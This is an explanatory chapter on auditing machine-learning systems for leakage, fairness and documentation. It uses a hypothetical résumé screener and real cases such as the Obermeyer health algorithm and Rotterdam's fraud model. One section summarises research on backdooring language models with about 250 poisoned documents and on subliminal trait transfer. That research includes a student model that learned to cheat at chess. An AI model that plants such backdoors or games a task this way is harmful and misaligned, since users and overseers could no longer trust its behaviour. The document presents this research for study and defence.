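The vendor reports 67%, but the model scores 60% on items that weren't in its training data. The leaked items might also be easier than the rest, since common questions are more likely to turn up in training data. The auditor can check by giving both sets to a similar model that wasn't trained on the leaked items. If that model scores no better on the leaked items, difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

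Leakage can also distort a fairness result. Suppose the test has 500 items about men and 500 about women, and 150 of the items about men and 50 of those about women have leaked. If the model again scores 95% on leaked items and 60% on the rest, it scores 70.5% on men and 63.5% on women, a 7-point gap caused entirely by leakage.

A search for exact duplicates can miss overlap between the training and test sets. For example, the same person may have applied to two of the vendor's clients with slightly different résumés, one of which ended up in the training set and the other in the test set. For long texts, auditors usually count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. Shi and colleagues calculated the share of each text's 13-grams that appeared anywhere in OLMo 2's training data, and accepted the text as unseen only if the share was below 20%. An earlier benchmark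 had allowed up to 80%. Under the stricter rule, no candidate passed from two of the sources, one of which was scientific papers from the arXiv repository.

The cut-off is a matter of judgement, because new documents often reuse old phrases. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined held-out texts from the Pile, a large public training set. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in the Wikipedia articles and 76.9% of those in the computer code also occurred in the training portion. No search of this kind will reliably find a paraphrased test question.

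### Whether someone planted records

People sometimes plant records in a dataset to change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 malicious documents were enough to give a language model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The number of documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text.

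A rule such as "no more than 0.1% of the data may come from unvetted sources" therefore protects a large model much less than it seems to. The figure of 250 shouldn't become a threshold either, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to planted data varies with its size and stage of training.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this robustness problem because their items don't contain the trigger. Reading a random sample of records won't help much either. It is more useful to find out who could add records and what review the records went through. In the vendor's dataset, applicants can write anything in their résumés but a recruiter supplies the label, so the first people to ask about are those who could alter both.

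### Why the same data can produce different models

Even a clean and complete dataset leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well, and the random starting weights and the order of the records help determine which set the vendor gets. D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines these random choices. The models scored almost the same on ordinary images held back from training but differed on corrupted ones.

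Underspecification causes model multiplicity. Two screening models that are each right about 85% of applicants can disagree about as many as 30% of them if they make their mistakes on different people. An applicant's rejection could then depend on the random seed used in training. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) describes this as both an opportunity and a danger. If an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups was available, the vendor can't justify the larger gap as necessary for accuracy.

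### Traits that pass through unrelated data

There is also evidence that a model can pick up things from its training data that a reader wouldn't find there. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and this model began to name owls as its favourite animal much more often.

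van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with other traits and models. In one case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. A simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. But the effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves, and one of the three models, Ministral, showed almost none.

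In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's. Another student, trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at a computer chess game, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before training.

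Researchers disagree about how much this should worry an auditor. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's question. One student gave answers containing "wolf" 97.9% of the time under the system prompt from its training, and 13.0% with an empty one. The effect also does not seem to transfer between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

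Dubiński and colleagues trained all the student models in their main experiments with LoRA, so their results don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. But many companies fine-tune with LoRA on text that another model wrote. Inspecting that text may reveal nothing, so the auditor should ask which model wrote it and whether that model shares a base model with the one under audit. The auditor should also run behavioural tests with the system prompt that real users get.

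### What an auditor without the data can infer

Most outside auditors never see the training data, but they can still try to work out whether a given record was in it. This is called membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) did this with black-box access to commercial classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier's outputs differ between records it was trained on and new ones. Classifiers trained on a hospital discharge dataset, where a person's inclusion is itself sensitive, could be vulnerable to this attack.

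With a language model, the usual evidence is how probable the model finds a text. Familiar text tends to score higher, but so does any text that is easy to predict. A stronger method therefore subtracts the score from a reference model, ideally one that never saw the text:

membership score = average log-probability under the audited model − average log-probability under the reference model

Early tests of whether a text was in a large language model's training data barely beat guessing. Duan and colleagues tried five methods on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and outside computer code no AUROC exceeded 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. They give two main reasons. Developers train these models on enormous datasets and use most texts only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. New documents also overlap so much with old ones that there is no clear line between "seen"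 and "unseen" text.

Other studies often got better results because of a flaw in their design. Researchers had used older texts as members and newer ones as non-members, so a method could succeed by detecting a text's date. Classifiers that did not use the language model at all could beat the published methods on such tests.

More computing power improves membership inference only up to a point. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models, which no ordinary auditor could afford. The attack's AUROC still stayed below 0.7 in realistic training conditions. It rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a small model with two passes over half as much data.

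#### One document or a collection

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They paired new documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to swap into the data for a late stage of OLMo 2's training. They reran that stage on 50 billion tokens (words or word fragments). As a reference they used the Allen Institute's official run, which had trained on the same data apart from the swaps and was a better reference than any real auditor would have.

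Even so, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, their basic test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had trained on once. Detection improved with repetition, and the test caught most papers somewhere between four and eight exposures. Part of the difficulty is that training on some scientific papers also raised the probability of similar papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted. A jump in a paper's score is therefore weak evidence that the model trained on that paper.

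Detecting that a model trained on a collection is much easier than detecting that it trained on a single document. With 13 matched pairs, a test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on one member of each pair. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a more realistic reference, the public version of the model from just before this stage. A publisher might therefore be able to show that a developer used its journal, but not prove it for any single article.

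#### Document-level statistics

In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) try to extract more information from each document and to report an error rate with the result.

1. Split the document into chunks and calculate several membership scores for each.
2. Merge these scores into one per chunk, with weights learned from documents whose membership is known.
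3. Combine the chunks with a formula that lets a few strong passages count for a lot, since a plain average would dilute them.
4. Compare the result with the scores of documents that the model certainly didn't train on.

The last step gives a p-value, a measure of how unusual the document would be if the model had never seen it:

p = (1 + number of unseen documents that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of unseen documents)

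If none of 99 unseen documents scores as high, p is 1/100, or 0.01.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the method identified 15.6% of the scientific papers in one model's original training data, about twice as many as the next best method. It identified 53% of the medical question-and-answer records that Niu and colleagues had used to fine-tune another model in two passes. The share of accusations that are false also depends on how much of the material the developer used. If a developer used 100 of a publisher's 1,000 papers, a detector with the rates reported for scientific papers would flag about 16 of those and 9 of the other 900, so more than a third of its accusations would be false. Niu and colleagues add a correction that limits the expected share of false accusations, to 10% in their tests. With the correction, the method identified only 11 to 13% of the scientific papers even when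 the model had trained on all of them.

To use the method, the auditor must see the probability of every token, which is grey-box access, although Niu and colleagues call it black-box. The auditor also needs some documents whose membership in the training data is known, possibly from the developer, and a set of documents the model was not trained on that otherwise resemble the suspect ones. The guarantee depends on that resemblance. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set of medical records with long answers, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit in one condition. Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on OLMo 2. The best reached an average AUROC of 0.68, and mismatched comparison texts could change a method's AUROC by as much as 0.42.

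*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem makes the tests unsound as evidence in a dispute. To know how often a test wrongly indicates that the disputed data was used, someone would have to run it on the same model trained without that data, and outsiders can't build that model. The objection also applies to Niu and colleagues' guarantee, because it assumes that comparable unseen documents can substitute for the missing model. This assumption is more plausible for records held back at random than for newer articles by different writers.

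One alternative that Zhang and colleagues recommend is for data owners to plant canaries in advance. These are unique strings that have no other reason to be in the training data. A publisher could draw one code at random from a list of 1,000 and print it in its articles. A model that was not trained on the articles would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that code a higher probability than the other 999, and calculating this chance doesn't require retraining a model.

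## Examining design decisions and documentation

Someone decided that the system should predict invitations to interview, and the vendor's dataset doesn't show why, even if every label in it is accurate. The auditor has to trace that decision, and others like it, through the records of the vendor and the retail chain.

| Decision | What the auditor asks about the screener | Record that can settle it |
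|---|---|---|
| Prediction target | Why predict invitations and not, say, job performance after a year? | The code that builds the label column, and design notes from that time |
| Features | Does the model receive postcodes or employment gaps? | The feature list in the training code, checked against the inputs of the model in use |
| Objective | How much worse is it to reject a strong candidate than to pass a weak one? | The error formula and its weights in the source code |
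| Groups tested | Did the vendor compare men with women, or older with younger applicants? | Dated results of the tests, because a test script alone doesn't show that anyone ran it |
| Model selection | Why did this candidate model win? | The comparison of candidates and the rule for choosing between them |
| Threshold | Why 0.60? | The retail chain's settings history and the email explaining the choice |
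| Rejected alternatives | What did the vendor try and drop? | Experiment logs, saved models and old versions of the code |

Code and settings show what a team did. The team's reasons are harder to establish because people can supply them afterwards, so a note written before the decision is better evidence of those reasons than an explanation given to the auditor.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

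The best-known audit of a prediction target is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. It examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider those of their patients who scored above the 55th.

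The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient, the researchers had the algorithm's score, the insurance claims used to calculate it, and the following year's costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and the researchers also knew what the developer had trained it to predict.

They tested calibration by race, where Y is the outcome being compared:

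average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among White patients with score R

The test result depended on the choice of Y. When Y was medical cost, Black and White patients were close. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The test failed when Y was health, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

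The developer had trained the algorithm to predict cost, and it did so accurately. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care that come with poverty and to worse relations between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

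The most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients flagged for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation of the group above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on either side were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health in the forecast year, information that could not be available when the forecast was made.

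A second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data and changed only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The highest-risk group from the chronic-conditions model accounted for less of the hospital's total cost (12.1%, compared with 16.5%) but more of its patients' chronic conditions (14.8%, compared with 10.5%).

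The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

An auditor who had only scores, race and costs would have passed this algorithm. Health records revealed the disparity but not its cause, which could equally have been a shortage of Black patients in the training data. The researchers found the cause because they knew the algorithm was trained to predict cost and could compare cost with health. They did not need the model's weights. More training data would not have fixed the disparity, since a better forecast of cost would still have understated need. Comparing the algorithm with rival products would not have revealed the problem, because an industry review of the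 ten most widely used algorithms also judged them on how well they predicted cost.

The equivalent test for the résumé screener compares men and women who score the same on a measure other than past invitations, such as the panel's judgement of who is qualified.

The weights in an objective can also cause harm. In 2021, The Washington Post reported from internal documents that Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes when ranking posts in 2017. The company treated reactions as a sign of engagement. By 2019, its data scientists had found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, and in 2020 it cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. Outsiders could have measured how much angry material appeared in people's feeds, but the multiplier was in Facebook's own records.

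### What each file showed in Rotterdam

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score welfare recipients for their risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) published its findings about the model in a series with WIRED. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the reporters spent nearly two years obtaining the code, the model and the training data.

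The source code and accompanying documents showed that the model used 315 variables, including age, gender, about 20 measures of language, and case workers' comments on people's appearance. The code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script, but said similar internal checks later led it to suspend the model. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. The model was "essentially random guessing", according to Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results.

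Having the model file allowed the reporters to run experiments. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both with the model. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women. When they did the same for knowledge of Dutch, people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. Comparing the real men and women would have understated the effect of gender, because other differences between them partly cancelled it. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's, but changing gender alone from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02.

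The training data supplied realistic profiles for these experiments, but it underrepresented young people. It contained 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model had therefore learned how to treat young people from very few examples, even though age was its most important variable. Rotterdam had refused to release this data for privacy reasons, but accidentally left it in the code of a file of charts it sent to the reporters.

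The city withheld the labels that recorded who had committed fraud, so Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates between groups or check whether men and women with the same score committed fraud equally often. Their experiments are good evidence that the model penalised people for being female or speaking poor Dutch, but they can't show how many innocent people it flagged in each group. Some of the altered records may also describe unlikely people, such as a person over 60 with a young child.

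### Asking why the developer didn't choose a fairer model

Because of model multiplicity, the vendor might have 40 candidate models that are all about 85% accurate but whose gaps in selection rates range from 6 to 17 percentage points. If it sold one with a 15-point gap, an auditor who can see the vendor's comparison of the candidates can ask why it chose that one. If the vendor kept no comparison, an auditor with the code and data can retrain the candidates.

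Evidence about design decisions can decide a discrimination case in the United States. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* describes the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases. The claimant first shows that a practice affects groups differently. The employer may reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant must then prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative to meet the same need without undue hardship.

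*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should be expected to search for less discriminatory models themselves. A company is unlikely to have found the fairest of all the equally accurate models by chance, so with some effort it can almost certainly find a fairer one.

#### "Fairness costs accuracy"

If one group contains a larger share of qualified people, a perfectly accurate screener will select a larger share of that group, so accuracy conflicts with equal selection rates. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out when this conflict matters. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its weighted false positive rate, with the weight set to 1 here.

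Suppose 360 of 600 men and 180 of 400 women are qualified. A perfect screener has a usefulness of 1 and passes 60% of the men and 45% of the women. Passing another 60 women, who are not qualified, closes the gap with the smallest loss of usefulness. There are 460 unqualified applicants, so the false positive rate rises to 60/460, or 0.13, and usefulness falls to 0.87. Any screener with a usefulness below 0.87 therefore has an alternative, at least in theory, that is just as useful and has no gap. In the earlier month of applications, the retail chain's screener had a usefulness of 0.72 − 0.16 = 0.56.

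The conflict arises only in models far more accurate than most. The result doesn't guarantee that anyone can train the alternative, because the calculation assumes the screener can pick out exactly the right people.

#### "The gain will vanish on new data"

A model can look fairer by chance on the applicants used to test it. After a dispute begins, a claimant can almost always build a model that beats the company's on the existing records by fitting it to them. Laufer and colleagues therefore propose that an alternative model should count only if someone can reasonably expect it to be as accurate as the company's, and significantly fairer, on people it hasn't yet judged.

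They also tested whether the gains hold on new data. They drew up to 100 models from a pool of retrained ones, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. On a dataset about predicting income, the gap shrank by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. The chosen random forests were also more useful than average, but the chosen logistic regression models were less useful. On a much smaller credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, no reduction was large enough to rule out chance.

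The objection therefore holds for only some datasets, and an auditor can check whether it holds for a particular one by using separate data to choose the model and to measure it. In the experiment, the search picked the model that later proved fairest in only 30% to 73% of trials on the income data, and in fewer than 2% on the credit data. A vendor that rejected a model that later proved fairer may have acted in good faith, so the auditor should judge the choice by the figures the vendor had at the time.

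#### "The search could go on for ever"

Companies can always train one more model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping:

stop when the expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c ÷ b

Here c is the cost of training another model, and b is the value the company puts on reducing the gap by one unit. If another model costs $200 and the company values each percentage point at $10,000, it should stop training when it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points. The company can't know this expected reduction, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the company can show to a court.

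On credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough. This largely answers the complaint about cost for models that are cheap to train, but less so for large models, where 60 training runs could be unaffordable. The auditor should also check b, because a company that puts a low value on fairness can justify stopping almost immediately.

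Retraining a model produces only small variations on one design. In the health study, changing what the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, and retraining with new random seeds, however many, would not have revealed that option. Hays and colleagues suggest that a company should work on other parts of the design once retraining stops yielding improvements.

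#### When the claimant can't retrain the model

Claimants rarely have the money or the data to train a rival to a large commercial model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes a cheaper method. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, draws a curve of the best accuracy available at each level of fairness, and uses a formula to estimate the curve for models the size of the disputed one. If the disputed model falls well short of the estimated curve, fairer alternatives probably exist. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data the developer used. The tests so far used artificial data, so the method needs trials on real systems before a court relies on it.

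US lenders now have less legal incentive to search for less discriminatory alternatives. NCLC, a consumer law centre, explains that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed from its credit rules the standard that let people prove discrimination by its effects, including the test for a less discriminatory alternative. The change took effect on 21 July. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The rule covers credit, so it doesn't change the employment law that would apply to the résumé screener.

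### Scoring what developers disclose

An auditor can ask for all these records, but the public depends on what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point.

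- 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power.
- 30 concern the model itself, including its tested abilities and risks, and how the company released it.
- 36 concern its use, including who uses it and how the company handles misuse.

Each indicator specifies what a company must disclose to earn the point. For example, one covers the five largest sources of licensed data, and another covers whether the company has measured the overlap between its training data and its tests. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the index team compiled the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

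The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 points in this area, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, so outsiders can't tell how much that overlap has inflated the published test results.

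The average was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. The two figures are not directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, the team made several others stricter, and half as many companies submitted reports. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped publishing particular facts. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

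A high score doesn't establish that a company's disclosures are true, because the scorers only compare its statements with the requirements of each indicator. A developer that trained on 15 trillion words but reported 10 trillion would earn the same point for disclosing the size of its data as one that reported the correct figure. The scorers' 89.4% agreement measures only how consistently they interpret the statements.

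The score doesn't measure good conduct either. A company can earn a point for describing how it pays and protects the people who produce its data, even if it treats them badly. It can also earn points for some information it doesn't have, if it says that it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it.

An auditor could adapt the index by recording, for each item, whether the vendor disclosed it and whether a record confirms the disclosure. If a vendor disclosed 30 of 40 items, its records might confirm 18 of those disclosures, contradict 2, and neither confirm nor contradict the other 10. A single score of 30 out of 40 would hide the two false statements.

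### Cards and decision logs

Developers publish much of this information in summaries called model cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these in 2019 and recommended that each card state the model's intended uses and break down its test results by group. A system card covers the wider product, including the safeguards around the model and the tests the developer ran before release. For the résumé screener, a model card could cover only the model that produces the score, but a system card should also describe the parser, the threshold and what recruiters see.

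Either kind of card is the developer's own account, usually written after the main decisions have been made. It is mainly useful to an auditor as a list of claims to check. To check a reported accuracy figure, the auditor needs the test set, the model version and the date. If the vendor writes that it "evaluated the model for bias", the auditor should ask for the results, since Rotterdam had a bias test in its code but never used it. The auditor must also check that the card describes the version the retail chain uses.

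A decision log is a dated record of each choice, the options considered, the figures available and the person who approved it. It is stronger evidence than a card if the team wrote it during the work, which the auditor can check by comparing its dates with those of code changes and test runs. A missing entry leaves the vendor's claim to have followed a responsible process unsupported, though it doesn't prove that the vendor skipped a step.

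Suppose the vendor's log contains this entry: "Chose model 12 over model 31. Accuracy 85.1% against 84.9%, gap 15 points against 7. Reason: higher accuracy." If the vendor tested both models on 2,000 applications, the difference in accuracy is four applications. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so accuracy was a poor reason to choose the model with more than twice the gap.

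## Collecting outputs to measure fairness

Design records can explain why the vendor sold a model with a 15-point gap, but the auditor has to use the screener's outputs to measure the gap. Goyal and colleagues found that more outputs help much more with this task than access to the model's internals does. However, an auditor who asks only for "the results" may receive a file that lacks the data needed for the chosen measure.

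| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can calculate |
|---|---|
| Decisions and group membership | Demographic parity gap, impact ratio |
| Decisions, group membership and true outcomes | Also true and false positive rates, and positive predictive value |
| Scores and group membership | Average scores, and selection rates at any threshold |
| Scores, group membership and true outcomes | All of the above at any threshold, and calibration |
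| Decisions and true outcomes, without group membership | Overall accuracy, but no comparison between groups |

Positive predictive value is the share of people who passed who were qualified. In the earlier month of applications, it was 240/300 = 0.80 for men and 120/140 = 0.86 for women. The higher value for women fits the other evidence that they had to meet a higher bar to pass the screener.

True outcomes are usually the hardest to get. The retail chain's staff records cover only people who passed, so the auditor still needs the panel's judgements for rejected applicants.

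### Group totals or individual records

The retail chain could send the auditor just eight numbers: the counts of qualified and unqualified applicants who passed and who failed, for men and for women. Statisticians call each group's four counts a confusion matrix. From these counts, the auditor can calculate every measure in the table's first two rows while learning little about any individual applicant.

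An auditor who has only totals is limited to the analyses they planned in advance. With totals for men and women, the auditor can't later examine women over 55, compare office jobs with warehouse jobs, or remove people who applied twice. Individual records allow all of this but pose a greater risk to privacy.

### Decisions or scores

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the threshold is 0.50. The screener passes 40 people from each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. The people who passed scored between 0.52 and 0.58 in the first group and between 0.80 and 0.95 in the second. If the chain gets more applications than its recruiters can read and raises the threshold to 0.60, the screener rejects everyone in the first group and still passes 40 people from the second.

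An auditor with only the decisions would have reported equal treatment and had no warning of this. With the scores, the auditor could have calculated the gap at 0.60 before anyone changed the setting.

Average scores are not enough to measure fairness, because two groups can have the same average but different spreads of scores. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give an example in which four members of one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while everyone in the other group scores 0.5, so both groups average 0.5. They also trained a model to reduce the difference between men's and women's average scores. The averages became almost equal, but the spread of scores still differed.

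Their alternative compares the whole distribution:

score gap = the difference between the groups' selection rates, averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1

The score gap is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution of scores. In the example with 100 applicants per group, suppose the people who passed averaged 0.55 in the first group and 0.875 in the second, and the rejected applicants' scores had the same distribution in both groups. The score gap is then 0.40 × (0.875 − 0.55) = 0.13. The measure weights all thresholds equally, including ones no employer would use, so the auditor should also report the gap between the groups at each threshold the chain might choose.

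### Real applicants or test cases

Records of real applicants are the right evidence for a claim about the people who apply to the retail chain. The auditor needs test cases to learn how the screener would treat people who haven't applied yet, such as the warehouse staff the chain plans to recruit, because the records can't show this.

*Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) suggests following every fairness claim with the question "Fair under what examples, and collected by whom?" It proposes that journalists, activists and expert witnesses, as well as the developer, each collect test cases and set a pass mark. For example, a warehouse workers' union could collect 500 résumés from experienced packers and require a résumé-screening model to pass at least 80% of those a panel considers qualified.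 If the union keeps the résumés private, the vendor can't tune the model to them. However, the result applies only to those 500 résumés, and a group that wants the model to fail can choose unusually difficult ones.

### What happens when the data is poor

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) used two public datasets to measure how much common faults in audit data distort the results. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, and a model predicted which of them would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and a model predicted which of them had public health insurance. The simulated auditor compared Black and White people in both audits, although the second dataset grouped Black and Native American people together.

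The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records and kept 30% for the audit, and repeated this with 100 random splits. They audited the complete 30% to get a baseline 95% confidence interval for the gap. They then damaged the audit data in various ways and checked how many of the new estimates fell inside the baseline interval. They also made versions of the data with a large artificial gap to see if the auditor would still find it.

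The simulated auditors had one of three kinds of access, each with a real precedent.

- Group totals only. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used such totals to examine an algorithm that looked for fraud in childcare benefits, and its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination.
- Individual records with the model's outputs, which ProPublica had when it examined COMPAS.
- Individual records without outputs. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, and trains a copy. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net rebuilt a welfare fraud model in a similar way.

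#### Group totals with added noise

Differential privacy is a method of publishing statistics that limits what anyone can learn about a single person. The publisher adds random noise, and a smaller value of a parameter called epsilon (ε) gives more privacy and more noise. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, the error in each count averages 1/ε people, which is 2 people at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.05. If the retail chain's count of 140 successful women were off by 20, the women's selection rate would appear to be 30% or 40% instead of 35%. In a group of 50 people, the same error would move the rate by 40 percentage points.

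Noisy totals were generally reliable in large samples. With more than 5,000 people, an auditor would usually have correctly identified whether a gap existed and whom it affected, even at ε = 0.05, while samples of 1,000 needed an ε of about 0.5. But with 5,000 people and ε = 0.05, fewer than half of the estimates fell inside the baseline interval, so noise at that level could still change whether a system passes a strict 10-point limit.

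#### Small samples

Cutting the individual records by 70% reduced the share of estimates inside the baseline interval from 100% to 68%. Very small samples sometimes reversed the finding. In one case, the true gap was −0.07, which disadvantaged Black parolees, but over 10% of samples of 1,000, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a disadvantage for White parolees instead.

Random sampling alone would reverse the sign less often, in roughly 1% and 5% of samples by the standard formula. The study's figures are probably higher because they also include variation between the 100 trained models and from repeated resampling. By either estimate, a sample of 500 is too small for a gap of this size.

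#### Missing predictors and missing values

A data holder may delete columns to protect privacy. This can change the measured fairness gap if the auditor has to run the model on the records, but not if the file already contains the model's outputs. Zaccour and colleagues removed predictors one at a time, starting with the least important. Estimates became unreliable after five to seven removals in the parole data, but after only two or three in the insurance data. Where the true gap was large, missing predictors made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which predictors the model uses may not notice that any are missing.

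Gaps in individual records are also harmful if they affect one group more than another. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values in the five most important columns, and only for the disadvantaged group, 28% of the estimates fell outside the baseline interval. The deletions created an apparent disparity between groups in data that had almost none, and hid part of the disparity in data that had a large one. The résumé screener could have this fault if its parser loses dates from two-column résumés and one group uses that layout more often.

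#### Rebuilding the model

Auditors who trained their own copy of the model got equally reliable results from samples of equal size, but they had to use most of their records for training. For the parole model, they needed about 160% more data to bring 90% of their estimates within the baseline interval. They also knew the model's type and exact settings, which an uncooperative company is unlikely to reveal.

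All the simulated auditors had true outcomes and correct group labels, and the simulations mostly tested one fault at a time. Real audit files often have several faults at once, so these results probably understate the problem.

### Why synthetic records hide gaps

A company may offer synthetic data, which is records that a program generates to resemble the real ones statistically. Zaccour and colleagues tested four such programs. At best, 8% of the estimates from synthetic records fell inside the baseline interval. In data from one program, PrivBayes, treatment appeared equal every time, even where the researchers had built in a large gap.

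Yuan and Wang are more optimistic in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025). They propose that auditors generate synthetic records as soon as they receive the real ones, then discard the originals so that hackers can't steal them. Across several models and datasets, fairness measures calculated from synthetic data differed from those calculated from real data by less than 0.1 on average, which they consider reasonably accurate.

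Their detailed results don't support that conclusion. For one model that predicted income, the gap in positive decisions between men and women was 0.193 on the real data and 0.011 on the synthetic data. An auditor with a limit of 0.10 would have failed the model on the real data and passed it on the synthetic data. The average error looks small partly because many of the real gaps were close to zero. Synthetic data can also exaggerate a gap. For a model trained on COMPAS data, the difference in false positive rates between men and women was 0.025 on the real data and 0.080 on the synthetic data.

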